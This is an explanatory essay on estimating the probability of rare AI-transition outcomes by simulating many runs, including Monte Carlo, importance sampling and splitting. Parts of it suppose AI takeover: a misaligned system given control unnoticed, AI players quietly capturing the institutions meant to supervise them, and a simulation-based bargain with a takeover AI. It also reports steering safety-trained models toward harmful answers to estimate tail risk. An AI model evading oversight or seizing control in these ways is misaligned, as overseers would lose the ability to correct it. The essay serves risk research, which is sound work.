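# Estimating the probability of rare AI outcomes by simulating the transition many times

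## Treating a one-off transition as one of many possible runs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The transition is the period in which people develop such AI and it spreads through the world, and it ends in some lasting state of affairs. Possible endings include human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over what happens next. If a forecaster thinks these endings are unlikely, estimating their probability means putting a number on a rare outcome of an event that has never happened and will happen only once.

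The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For the period up to 2030 alone, the medians were 0.08% and 1%.

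These figures are hard to prove wrong, because reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be consistent with both 2% and 10%. An insurer who quotes a 2% chance of a house fire can look at thousands of houses, but an AI forecaster has no equivalent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: counting similar past cases (induction), working from an accepted theory (deduction), or relying on judgement (the subjective way). They reject induction for AI because AI lacks a reference class, meaning a set of past or imagined cases to which the forecaster can assign the new one.

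AI may have too many reference classes. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried different ways of combining and interpreting them and got starting probabilities for human extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than 1,600 times. A method whose results depend this much on the choice of comparison still relies heavily on judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", a person's own probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe.

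Some of the confusion is about what the probability refers to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who states a probability to define the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the time period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. For example, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity needs a separate probability from a permanent loss of human control over the future. Survivors of the disaster might be able to rebuild, while people could lose control permanently through slow institutional change in which nobody dies.

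### Runs, ensembles and three kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster with no past cases to count can try to create some. A run is one complete version of the transition, played out in a computer model, a game or a thought experiment. An ensemble is a set of runs that differ in their inputs, in chance events or in both. If 30 of an ensemble's 1,000 runs end in extinction, the forecaster has a frequency of 3%, which is at least the same kind of figure the insurer has.

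Runs can differ by chance even when they have the same starting conditions and rules. For example, a tired engineer might notice a fault in one run and miss it in another. Runs can also differ because the modeller doesn't know the true values of the model's inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow or how often a safety test catches a dangerous system. Modellers usually handle this parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, from ranges the modeller thinks reasonable, and records the spread of results.

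Model error is the difference between the model's structure and how the world works. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) illustrates it with an asteroid that might hit the Earth. The positions, velocities and masses of the bodies are parameters. The model determines whether the calculation includes the asteroid's internal structure, the other planets and the Sun. A modeller who wrongly leaves out Jupiter can run the calculation a million times over every plausible velocity and get a very precise wrong answer. More runs reduce the error from having too few runs, but they don't correct the model.

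An ensemble of models built on different theories can cover some doubt about structure, but only among the alternatives that somebody thought of. Kwakkel and Auping (2021), in *Reaction*, recommend such ensembles for social questions, where several theories usually fit the limited data.

### Lustick and Tetlock's argument for replaying history

The fullest case for working this way comes from outside AI. In *The simulation manifesto* (2021), the political scientist Ian Lustick and the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock make it for intelligence agencies. They start from two ways of thinking. An analyst with the inside view knows one case in depth and asks, for example, why the Soviet Union did what it did and what it might do next. An analyst with the outside view thinks statistically and asks how often threats of a given type come from actors of a given type in situations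 of a given type.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies faced a much wider range of threats, and the regional specialists who staffed most of their desks had little training in outside-view questions. New sensors and cheap computing then gave the agencies large amounts of data that they had no clear idea how to use. Lustick and Tetlock argue that more case knowledge or more statistics would not have solved the problem, because neither can anticipate rare events with large effects, such as sneak attacks and pandemics. Case knowledge explains how one actor has behaved so far, but a sneak attack departs from that behavior. Statistics require many past events of the same type, and a rare event has few or no precedents.

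A statistician can get more cases of a rare event by loosening its definition. Someone interested in a country's dominant region breaking away from the rest could count every secession, or every civil war, but each step adds cases that resemble the original question less. *Studying the Edge of the State Space* (Garces, Reichert and Lustick, 2014) reviews three earlier proposals for getting more data on rare events, then offers simulation as a way past their limits. The "state space" is, in effect, the full set of conditions a political system could be in. A simulation can trace many paths through this space, rather than the single one history took, and some of them can pass near the edge, where the rare events are.

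Lustick and Tetlock want simulation to produce "replays of history". A replay needs starting conditions, a causal theory, and chance. Roughly speaking, the specialist supplies the starting conditions, because setting up a country in a computer takes detailed knowledge of who lives there and who holds power. The theory comes from social science, which rests on many cases, so the model's rules reflect the outside view. Random draws supply the chance. The analyst runs the model forward many times, then changes a policy and runs it again. That comparison matters more to Lustick and Tetlock than a bare forecast, since an agency planning for a disaster needs to know how its actions would change the odds.

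The idea is older than their manifesto. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, which Tetlock edited with Aaron Belkin in 1996, contains a chapter by Lars-Erik Cederman called "Rerunning History". Lustick had also spent some 25 years building simulations of countries, including one of Bangladesh that he used in 2013 to help the US government think about an election there.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"* describe the aim as a viewpoint from which the actual world is "a sample from a large distribution of possible trajectories." The possible trajectories are like balls in an urn, where a few are black and the world draws only once. The probability of a black ball is the share of black balls in the urn, and a single draw gives very little evidence about that share. A great many people would see a white ball drawn and conclude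 that the danger had never been serious. But suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that 2% of the balls are black and that 40% are. The chance of drawing white is 98% in the first case and 60% in the second, so a white ball moves the odds only from even to about 62 to 38 in favor of the first.

Lustick applies the same reasoning to the past. Lustick (2016), *Computer Assisted Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligence Purposes*, a set of slides for a National Academies meeting, arranges possible worlds in nested groups, from the merely possible through the plausible and the probable to the one actual world. Every world except the actual one is a counterfactual, and this holds for last year as much as for next year. Lustick lists simulation tools that give discrete answers to questions about actual outcomes under "impossible". A simulation may show which outcomes are common, but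 it cannot predict which one will happen.

The argument seems to carry over only in part to transformative AI. Pandemics and sneak attacks are rare, but they have happened, and the theories of political behaviour used in a simulated Bangladesh have at least been tested against elections in other countries. A model of the transition needs rules for how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave and how governments would respond, and there are no earlier cases from which to learn those rules. Simulation is needed more here than in Lustick and Tetlock's examples, but the evidence for building one is weaker. Even for ordinary politics, the proposal met resistance. Kwakkel and Auping deny that frequencies in a model are probabilities in the world, and Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasts and decisions*, would judge simulations by whether they lead to better decisions.

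### A transition with three steps

A small example shows what an ensemble does. Suppose the bad outcome needs three things to happen in order. A company builds an AI system with goals that nobody intended (probability 0.5). The company puts the system in charge of something important before anyone notices (0.4). Attempts to regain control then fail for good (0.1). The numbers are invented. Each of the later two is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is

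0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

To simulate one run, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the first step toward the bad outcome happens, and the computer draws again for the second step. Otherwise the run ends well. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 get past the first step, about 200 get past the second, and about 20 reach the bad outcome.

The count will usually differ from 20. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from 20, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4, so a second batch with fresh random numbers might well show 17 or 23. With 10,000 runs the count is about 200, give or take 14, so the estimated frequency is typically within about 0.14 percentage points of the true value. With only 100 runs, there is a 13% chance of seeing no bad outcomes.

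Multiplying three numbers is easy to do by hand. Simulation becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of steps, when the steps affect one another, or when the order of events matters, because then there may be no short formula. The simple case is still useful because the right answer is known, which makes it easier to see how much that answer leaves out.

For a real transition, numbers like the example's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would probably come from forecasters such as those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the simulation's result would depend on their judgements. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of the last number and thinks it equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. These average 0.1, so an ensemble that draws one or the other afresh for each run still shows about 20 bad outcomes in 1,000. But if the number is a fixed fact about the world, the true rate is either 2 in 1,000 or 38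 in 1,000. The count alone therefore does not separate chance within a run from uncertainty about the parameters.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is exact as long as each one is conditional on the steps before it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about its own product of probabilities, which does not require the steps to be independent. People go wrong when they estimate each step separately. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. The three probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.02 in the careful world, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.18 in the reckless one. Someone who averages each step over the two worlds gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 again and reports 2%. The correct figure is 3.8%, because recklessness raises all three probabilities together and nearly all the bad outcomes happen in the reckless world.

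The example also has only one path to disaster. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of several premises, and Carlsmith treats the result as a lower bound because a catastrophe can happen without every premise being true. If a second path had a 1% chance, and the two paths could not both occur, the total would rise from 2% to 3%. Carlsmith also worries that people are reluctant to call anything very probable, so each extra premise tends to pull the product down. If a forecaster split the toy transition more finely and gave each of three added steps a cautious 0.9, the estimate would fall from 2% to 1.5% without any new evidence. But a forecaster who merges the steps and judges the conclusion in one go may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

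Behind these gaps is the chance that the whole picture is mistaken. Ord and colleagues give a formula for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

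The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that it makes little difference to an estimate of 10% if the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand. But that would be a very generous assumption for a three-step model of something as complicated as the AI transition. Suppose the model gives the bad outcome a 2% chance, and the forecaster thinks the model has a 70% chance of being adequate. If the forecaster would put the bad outcome at 10% given an inadequate model, the total is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 4.4%. More than two thirds of that comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Even a million more runs would not change the 30% chance that the model is inadequate.

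### Where reruns come from

Researchers have five main ways of getting more than one run:

- **Real repetitions.** Biologists can start many populations from the same ancestor and watch them evolve apart. Social scientists can give separate groups of people the same starting point, and history now and then puts different societies in similar situations.
- **Expert counterfactuals.** Historians and political scientists judge how easily a past event, such as the outbreak of a war, could have gone another way.
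- **Equation models.** A modeller writes part or all of the transition as a set of equations and uses Monte Carlo simulation to draw the inputs.
- **Human games.** In a tabletop exercise, people take the parts of governments, companies or AI systems in an unfolding scenario. One session gives one run.
- **Language-model games.** AI systems that produce text take those parts instead, so researchers can play the same scenario many more times.

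## What a frequency across simulated runs means

The real transition happens only once, so if 2% of the runs in an ensemble end in extinction, it is not obvious what a reported 2% chance of extinction is a share of. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with tomorrow. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) gives the usual technical answer for a 70% chance of rain, which is that a weather service has simulated tomorrow many times and rain fell in 70% of the simulations. Before computer models, forecasters compared the day's wind and pressure with records from earlier weeks and years, so a 70% chance summarised real days. A percentage from simulations is a statement about a model, and the paper describes its link to physical reality as not completely clear.

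A weather service issues a forecast every day and can check later whether rain fell on about 70% of the days for which it forecast 70%. Someone forecasting the outcome of the AI transition will never have many transitions to check against, so the meaning of the probability matters more. Philosophers have mainly understood probabilities of this kind as frequencies in imagined repetitions, as physical tendencies, or as degrees of belief.

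### Imagined repetitions

Hypothetical frequentism defines an outcome's probability as the value its frequency would approach over an endless series of repetitions. On this definition, a 2% chance of extinction means that if the transition were repeated forever, the proportion of repetitions ending in extinction would approach 2%. Simulating the transition many times seems to produce the start of that series.

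The philosopher Alan Hájek gave fifteen arguments against the definition. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* opens with Hájek's comparison of these arguments to the stab wounds in *Murder on the Orient Express*, many of which could have been fatal alone.

One difficulty is that nobody knows what an endless series of transitions would look like. Someone can toss a coin twice under nearly the same conditions, but a second transition would need a second humanity with the same history and no memory of the first transition. If the copy were exact and the laws of nature were deterministic, every repetition would end the same way, and the frequency of any outcome would be 0% or 100%. So the repetitions have to differ somehow, and the definition doesn't specify how.

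The frequency also depends on the order of the series. Suppose the series contains infinitely many extinctions and infinitely many survivals. Listing one extinction after every 49 survivals gives a frequency of 2%, while listing the same worlds with one extinction after every survival gives 50%, and both lists include every world. Possible worlds have no order in time to settle the choice, as coin tosses do. Even a fair coin could land heads forever, which would give heads a frequency of 100%. A frequentist can reply that this has probability zero, but that reply relies on the concept of probability, which the frequency is supposed to define.

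These arguments count more against the definition than against simulation. An ensemble of computer runs is finite and ordered, and its programmer has specified exactly what varies, so the frequency settles down as the runs accumulate. But the value it settles on is a property of the program. The programmer had to assign probabilities to the program's random draws before running it, and those probabilities had to come from a source other than the simulation.

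### Tendencies and beliefs

A propensity, or objective chance, is a physical set-up's tendency to produce an outcome in a single case. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has a 50% propensity to decay within an hour, even if no other atom of its kind ever exists. If extinction has a propensity in this sense, a 2% chance of extinction is a feature of the world as it stands and doesn't depend on any repetitions.

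An ensemble would estimate this propensity if its runs started from the true present state and reproduced the mechanisms of the transition, including the chance events. No existing ensemble comes close to doing this. Most also draw their parameters at random, which treats fixed but unmeasured quantities as if they were matters of chance. The propensity may also be far from 2%. If the outcome depends mostly on facts already in place, it could be close to 0% or 100% even when every well-informed forecaster says 2%.

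On the remaining reading, the 2% is a forecaster's degree of belief, or credence, that the outcome will occur. The forecaster enters beliefs about the parts of the transition, and the simulation calculates what they imply about the whole. Two forecasters with different beliefs can therefore run the same program and get 2% and 10% without either making a calculation error.

Before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning and *The New York Times* gave her 85%. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) objects to reading such figures as objective frequencies, because they are so sensitive to the modellers' subjective decisions. They may still be frequencies relative to the method that produced them. A figure of 72% would then mean that about 72% of the candidates given that chance by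 the method win. A modeller can check the method against past data and adjust it, which ties the modeller's beliefs to external evidence. This can work at least in part for elections because they recur, but a method that has produced one probability for one transition has no past forecasts to compare with outcomes.

Today, the headline figure from an AI ensemble seems to make sense only as a degree of belief. This is also the least impressive interpretation, because the simulation can make a forecaster's beliefs consistent and reveal consequences the forecaster had missed, but it adds no observations.

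### The reference class problem

Someone who treats the number as a belief still has to decide what the belief should be. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rates for 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners differ, and this person belongs to all three groups. The reference class problem is that the probability of a single case depends on the class we assign it to, and often nothing about the case determines which class is right. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because the class of people exactly like this one has only one member.

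Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem also affects theories based on propensity and belief, or at least the versions that offer any guidance about what to expect, though many philosophers regard it as a defect of frequency theories alone. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) uses this result to argue that replacing propensities with credences does not avoid the problem. Anyone who does this still has to work out which objective considerations should constrain the credences.

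According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but they cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what the transition is.

A modeller can simulate cases instead of looking for real ones, but has to decide what counts as another run of the same transition by holding some things fixed and letting others vary. Every run might start from the present, with today's companies, chip factories and governments. Or the runs might start in 1950, so that in some of them the Soviet Union leads the world in computing, or AI arrives a century later than it did here. Both sets of runs simulate the transition, but there is no reason to expect the same share of disasters in each.

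The choice matters even with the starting date settled. Suppose that in some model disaster follows in 1% of runs if the United States and China have a working treaty on AI, and in 7% if they don't. If two modellers agree entirely about how the model works, but one assumes no treaty in any run and the other assumes a treaty in half of them, the first will report 7% and the second 4%.

Hájek would treat conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, disaster has a probability only given some condition, and 7% and 4% are both correct under different conditions. Hájek concedes that this leaves a practical problem, since anyone who has to act must still choose which condition to use. A sensible rule for simulation is to hold fixed what the modeller knows and vary what the modeller doesn't know. This rule is hard to follow fully, because people who know an AI company well know hundreds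 of things that no variable in a model represents, such as which managers trust each other, and some of those things might matter a good deal.

### Two ensembles that both report 10%

The odds for a single run are the same whether a 10% risk comes from luck or from ignorance about the inputs, but the source of the risk greatly affects what anyone can learn from the run.

Imagine 1,000 worlds, where a world is one setting of all the parameters, including those that nobody knows. In an equal-risk ensemble, every world has a 10% chance of disaster each time it runs. In a doomed-or-safe ensemble, 100 worlds always end in disaster and 900 never do, whatever happens by chance along the way. If the modeller runs each world once, both ensembles produce about 100 disasters. If the modeller runs each world twice, with fresh random numbers the second time, they look very different:

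| | Equal-risk ensemble | Doomed-or-safe ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with two disasters | about 10 | 100 |
| Worlds with one disaster | about 180 | 0 |
| Worlds with no disaster | about 810 | 900 |
| Risk in a world's next run, after one safe run | 10% | 0% |
| Risk in a world's next run, after one disaster | 10% | 100% |

If every world has the same 10% risk, two independent reruns of a randomly chosen world both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If instead 10% of worlds always fail and the rest never do, both reruns fail 10% of the time. In that case, one safe run proves that the world is safe, whereas under equal risk the world's estimated risk stays at 10%.

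Real uncertainty probably falls somewhere between. If half the worlds carry a 2% risk and half carry 18%, the average is still 10%. Two reruns of the same world both fail 1.64% of the time, and one safe run lowers the estimated risk of the next from 10% to about 9.3%. In general, if p is a world's own risk, the probability that both reruns fail is

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

Here E is the average over worlds, and the variance Var(p) measures how much the risk differs between worlds. The variance is 0 in the equal-risk ensemble and 0.09 in the doomed-or-safe ensemble, the largest possible value when the average risk is 10%.

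The difference affects what people should do. Suppose humanity has to get through ten generations of AI systems. If each generation brings a separate 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If instead the world is either doomed or safe from the start, the total risk stays at 10%, and surviving the first generation is strong evidence that later ones will be safe too. Research is also worth more in the doomed-or-safe case, because the 10% reflects ignorance of a fact that somebody might discover in advance, such as whether current training methods can give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

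The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks the real situation is close to doomed-or-safe. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes and disputes a comment in which Soares distinguishes a 20% chance that humanity makes it from the claim that 20% of Everett branches make it. Everett branches are the parallel histories into which the universe constantly divides, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and they are about the nearest thing in physics to a real ensemble of reruns. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", so that almost all the branches starting from here end the same way and people don't know which way. For example, someone might put even odds on survival because they can't tell whether the technical problem is easy enough for a muddling civilisation to solve, even though the answer is the same in every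 branch.

Matolcsi thinks the world is more chaotic than that. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, for example, and many other accidents could affect whether anyone makes AI safe in time. In the discussion under the post, Soares agrees that the starting point matters. Over fifty years, quantum chance changes who is born, and a different population might handle the problem better. Over a few years, Soares expects chance to change much less. The starting date therefore affects both how large the risk is and how much of a 10% risk is luck. The later the runs start, the more they should resemble the doomed-or-safe ensemble. Soares still thinks that people who are unsure which way a deterministic world will go have reason to try to save it.

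A modeller can run each parameter setting many times instead of once to show how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the settings and how much from chance. The split still depends on which inputs the modeller fixes for each setting and which are drawn at random in each run. For example, fixing the difficulty of the technical problem while drawing a company's carelessness at random already decides much of the answer.

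### How sampling changes the frequency

The average of 10% is not reliable either. Jan Kwakkel and Willem Auping raised this objection to Lustick and Tetlock's programme in *Reaction*, a commentary in *Futures & Foresight Science*. They ask whether one can translate the frequencies of outcomes in an ensemble directly into real-world probabilities, and answer, "For obvious reasons, you cannot." The frequencies depend on which values of each input the modeller treats as likely, and on whether the inputs vary independently or together.

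Suppose a model ends in disaster whenever AI capability doubles in less than six months, and the modeller knows only that the doubling time is between 3 and 24 months. If the computer draws the doubling time evenly from that range, 3/21 of the runs, or about 14%, end in disaster. A second modeller expresses the same range as 0.5 to 4 doublings a year and has the computer draw evenly from that. Now 2/3.5 of the runs, or about 57%, end in disaster. Both modellers thought they were assuming as little as possible. Correlation between the inputs also affects the frequency of disaster, as in the example of the careful and reckless worlds.

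### Mapping conditions instead of counting outcomes

Kwakkel and Auping's alternative is exploratory modelling, which grew out of work in the early 1990s on what a modeller can usefully do without good data. The modeller runs the model across the whole range of inputs, without claiming that some settings are more likely than others, and looks for the conditions that lead to each outcome. In one technique, scenario discovery, the modeller searches the runs for combinations of inputs typical of the outcome of interest. In the doubling example, this would show that disaster follows when the doubling time is under six months, which the modellers who got 14% and 57% could both accept.

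The runs can use different theories. *Reaction* cites a study of home-grown terrorism that used two rival explanations and looked for policies that worked under either. An outcome that never appears can also be informative. In a study of the American shale boom that *Reaction* describes, a global energy model showed low oil prices from 2010 to 2020 under every condition the modellers explored. This result contradicted conventional wisdom at NATO, where the modellers presented it, and they could explain it from the causes built into the model.

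That example is less reassuring than Kwakkel and Auping intend. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of the period from 2011 to mid-2014, and the price collapsed only after that. An outcome may be missing from every run because the world can't produce it or because the model can't. This is a serious limitation for a forecaster worried about rare disasters.

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) argues that researchers should examine their models closely. It says researchers' authority should come from the strength of their explanations and from how severely and in how many ways they have tested them, and that they should mainly report insights about the real world instead of model results. By that standard, an AI modeller who finds disasters only in runs with fast doubling should find out why they happen there and whether the same mechanism would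 still operate if the model's assumptions changed.

Some decisions require a probability, which a map of conditions doesn't provide. If a costly safety measure helps only when capability doubles in under six months, whether to pay for it depends on how likely such fast doubling is. Sometimes one policy does well under every condition on the map, which makes the probability unnecessary, but such a policy may not exist.

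### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can accept what Kwakkel and Auping say about sampling and draw a different conclusion. Of course the frequency depends on the sampling, because that is where the forecaster's beliefs enter the calculation. Let θ be one complete setting of the inputs and X the disaster. Then

P(X) = Σ P(X | θ) × P(θ),

where the sum runs over all the possible settings. Suppose the computer draws each setting in proportion to how likely the forecaster thinks it is, and the forecaster also accepts the model's risk for each setting. As the runs accumulate, their frequency approaches the forecaster's own probability of disaster. In the doubling example, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a doubling time under six months should get 30%. The figures of 14% and 57% came from ways of sampling that did not match this person's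 beliefs.

The reply is correct, but its conditions are hard for a forecaster to meet. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, any of which might be correlated, and nobody has thought carefully about all of them. In practice, a modeller assumes that most inputs are independent and picks convenient distributions for the rest, so the output may be a probability that nobody holds. The forecaster also has to trust the model's structure, and anyone who doubts it should correct the frequency for model error.

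Kwakkel and Auping point to work that combines the two approaches by first using scenario discovery to find out which conditions matter, then making a Bayesian assessment of how probable those conditions are. One reader may give fast doubling a 5% chance and another 40%, but both can use the same runs and see exactly where they disagree. While forecasters differ so widely about the inputs, this seems a better way to publish an AI ensemble than reducing it to a single percentage.

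### Rerunning the transition in a future simulation

A later civilisation might be able to rerun the transition literally. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed ancestor simulations, in which a technologically mature civilisation simulates its forebears in enough detail for them to be conscious. Matolcsi proposes a version for bargaining with AI. If humanity gets through the transition and comes to control much of the universe, Matolcsi argues, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI and reward any AI that takes over but leaves the people alone. A real AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare real people. The same runs could also be used to count how often AI takes over. Each run would need a society capable of building the AI, the AI itself with the goals its training produced, and surroundings the AI could not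 tell from reality. If simulations cannot provide this, Matolcsi suggests using physical planets on which life evolves under observation. For ethical reasons the proposal prefers actors or unconscious imitations to conscious simulated people, but the count would be accurate only if these stand-ins made the same mistakes as real researchers. The simulators would also have to choose the starting conditions. Matolcsi suggests making some of the simulated civilisations less coordinated and less prepared than ours, which might help the bargain but would bias the count.

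## How simulation estimates rare outcomes

The simplest way to estimate how often a rare outcome happens is to run the simulation many times and count. This gets expensive quickly. If the outcome has probability p in each of N independent runs, the variance of its observed frequency is p(1 − p)/N. The relative error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of p, is therefore

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. An outcome with a similar probability, p = 0.001, should occur about 10 times in 10,000 runs, which gives the estimate a relative error of about 32%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 runs, or about 100 million if the probability is one in a million. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) uses the relative error to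 show why direct Monte Carlo is inefficient for rare events.

How much this matters depends on how slow or expensive each run is. An equation model that takes a thousandth of a second per run can complete 100 million runs in a little over a day. A tabletop exercise that takes a dozen people a day will never be run 1,000 times. For the 2% outcome in the earlier three-step transition, 10,000 runs were enough for a relative error of 7%, so a forecaster with a fast model can estimate a risk of a few percent by simply counting how often the outcome occurs. The methods below are for much rarer outcomes, or for runs that are slow or expensive.

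### When no run ends badly

A small ensemble may contain no disasters at all. If a disaster has probability p, the chance that N independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the solution of

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If N runs all end without a disaster, and N is more than about 30, the upper 95% limit on the probability of a disaster is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. The limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 safe runs and about 10% after 30 safe exercises, so 30 safe exercises don't rule out a risk that most people would find appalling. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million safe runs.

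Drug regulators rely on the rule when a trial shows no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no cases to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same advice applies to simulated transitions. If the organisers of a game record only open conflict, they may count a session as safe even though the AI players gradually took over the institutions meant to supervise them.

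The runs also have to be independent. Thirty sessions with the same players and opening scenario provide less information than thirty independent ones, so the true limit is above 10%.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a disaster needs three stages in order, each with a 0.1 chance of following from the one before. Its probability is 0.001. In 3,000 plain runs there will be about 3 disasters, so the estimate of that probability will have a relative error of 58%.

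Importance sampling makes the rare outcome more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If the modeller raises each stage's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, one run in eight ends in disaster, or about 375 of the 3,000. Each of these runs is now 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times more likely than it should be, so it counts as 1/125 of a disaster. The corrected frequency is 375/125 out of 3,000, which is 0.001 again, but the relative error is now about 5%.

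In general, let p(x) be the probability of a complete run x in the original model and q(x) its probability in the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal. The modeller draws N runs from the proposal and calculates

P(X) ≈ (1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in the disaster X and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is correct on average as long as every disastrous run that is possible in the original model is also possible in the proposal.

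A method that is correct on average can still produce a single estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose the same model contains a second route to disaster, which also has a probability of 0.001 and never coincides with the first. It might begin when cautious governments put all AI development into one project. Suppose also that the modeller has biased the runs toward recklessness, which makes this route 100 times rarer in the simulation. In 3,000 runs there is a 97% chance that it never appears, and the estimate comes out near 0.001, half the true total. If it appears once, that run counts 100 times and pushes the estimate to about 3.4%, which is 17 times too high. The modeller usually gets the low figure, with no warning that a route is missing. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that cases are easy to find where a poorly designed proposal distribution does much worse than plain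 Monte Carlo.

The best proposal would generate only disasters, in their true proportions, but a modeller who could build it would already know the probability being estimated. In practice, the modeller needs to know roughly how disasters happen by each important route. Pooling runs from several altered models gives some protection against gaps in that knowledge. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) pools runs in this way to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

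Language models suit these methods because researchers can repeat the real event by asking the same model the same question thousands of times, with chance variation in the answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most predictable answer to each, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

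To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model. They took the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and added a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted the answers with the formula above. The results generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works because a computer can calculate exactly how likely each version of the model was to write a given answer. A modeller can make the same calculation for a set of equations with explicit random draws. The method doesn't work for a tabletop exercise, because nobody can calculate how much more likely a player became to order a blockade after the organisers made the briefing more alarming.

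### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and puts more of the runs near the disaster. It treats the small probability as a product of larger conditional ones, as in the earlier three-step transition. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates both splitting and importance sampling to the 1950s.

In the three-stage example, the computer starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first stage. It saves the state of the simulated world in each of those, then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh random numbers. About 100 of these reach the second stage, and the computer saves their states and starts another 1,000 runs from them. About 100 of these last runs end in disaster. The estimated probability of disaster is the product of the three fractions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

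Each of the three fractions has a relative error of √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%. When relative errors are small and independent, they combine in a product by adding their squares, so the total is √3 × 9.5%, or about 16%, compared with 58% for plain simulation with the same 3,000 runs. The 16% figure somewhat understates the error because the restarted runs share ancestors. If some saved states are much closer to disaster than others, the estimate depends heavily on which ones the runs happened to reach.

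Splitting needs a simulation that the modeller can stop and restart, and a measure of how close a run has come to disaster. The organisers of a tabletop exercise could meet the first requirement by writing down the position at the height of a crisis and giving it to ten new teams. Finding a good measure is harder. If a modeller ranks runs by how much computing power AI systems control and restarts from the highest, runs in which people slowly hand decisions to AI but keep control of the hardware would score low, and splitting would drop most of them early. If the disaster comes in a single jump, splitting gains nothing because there is no intermediate stage to restart from.

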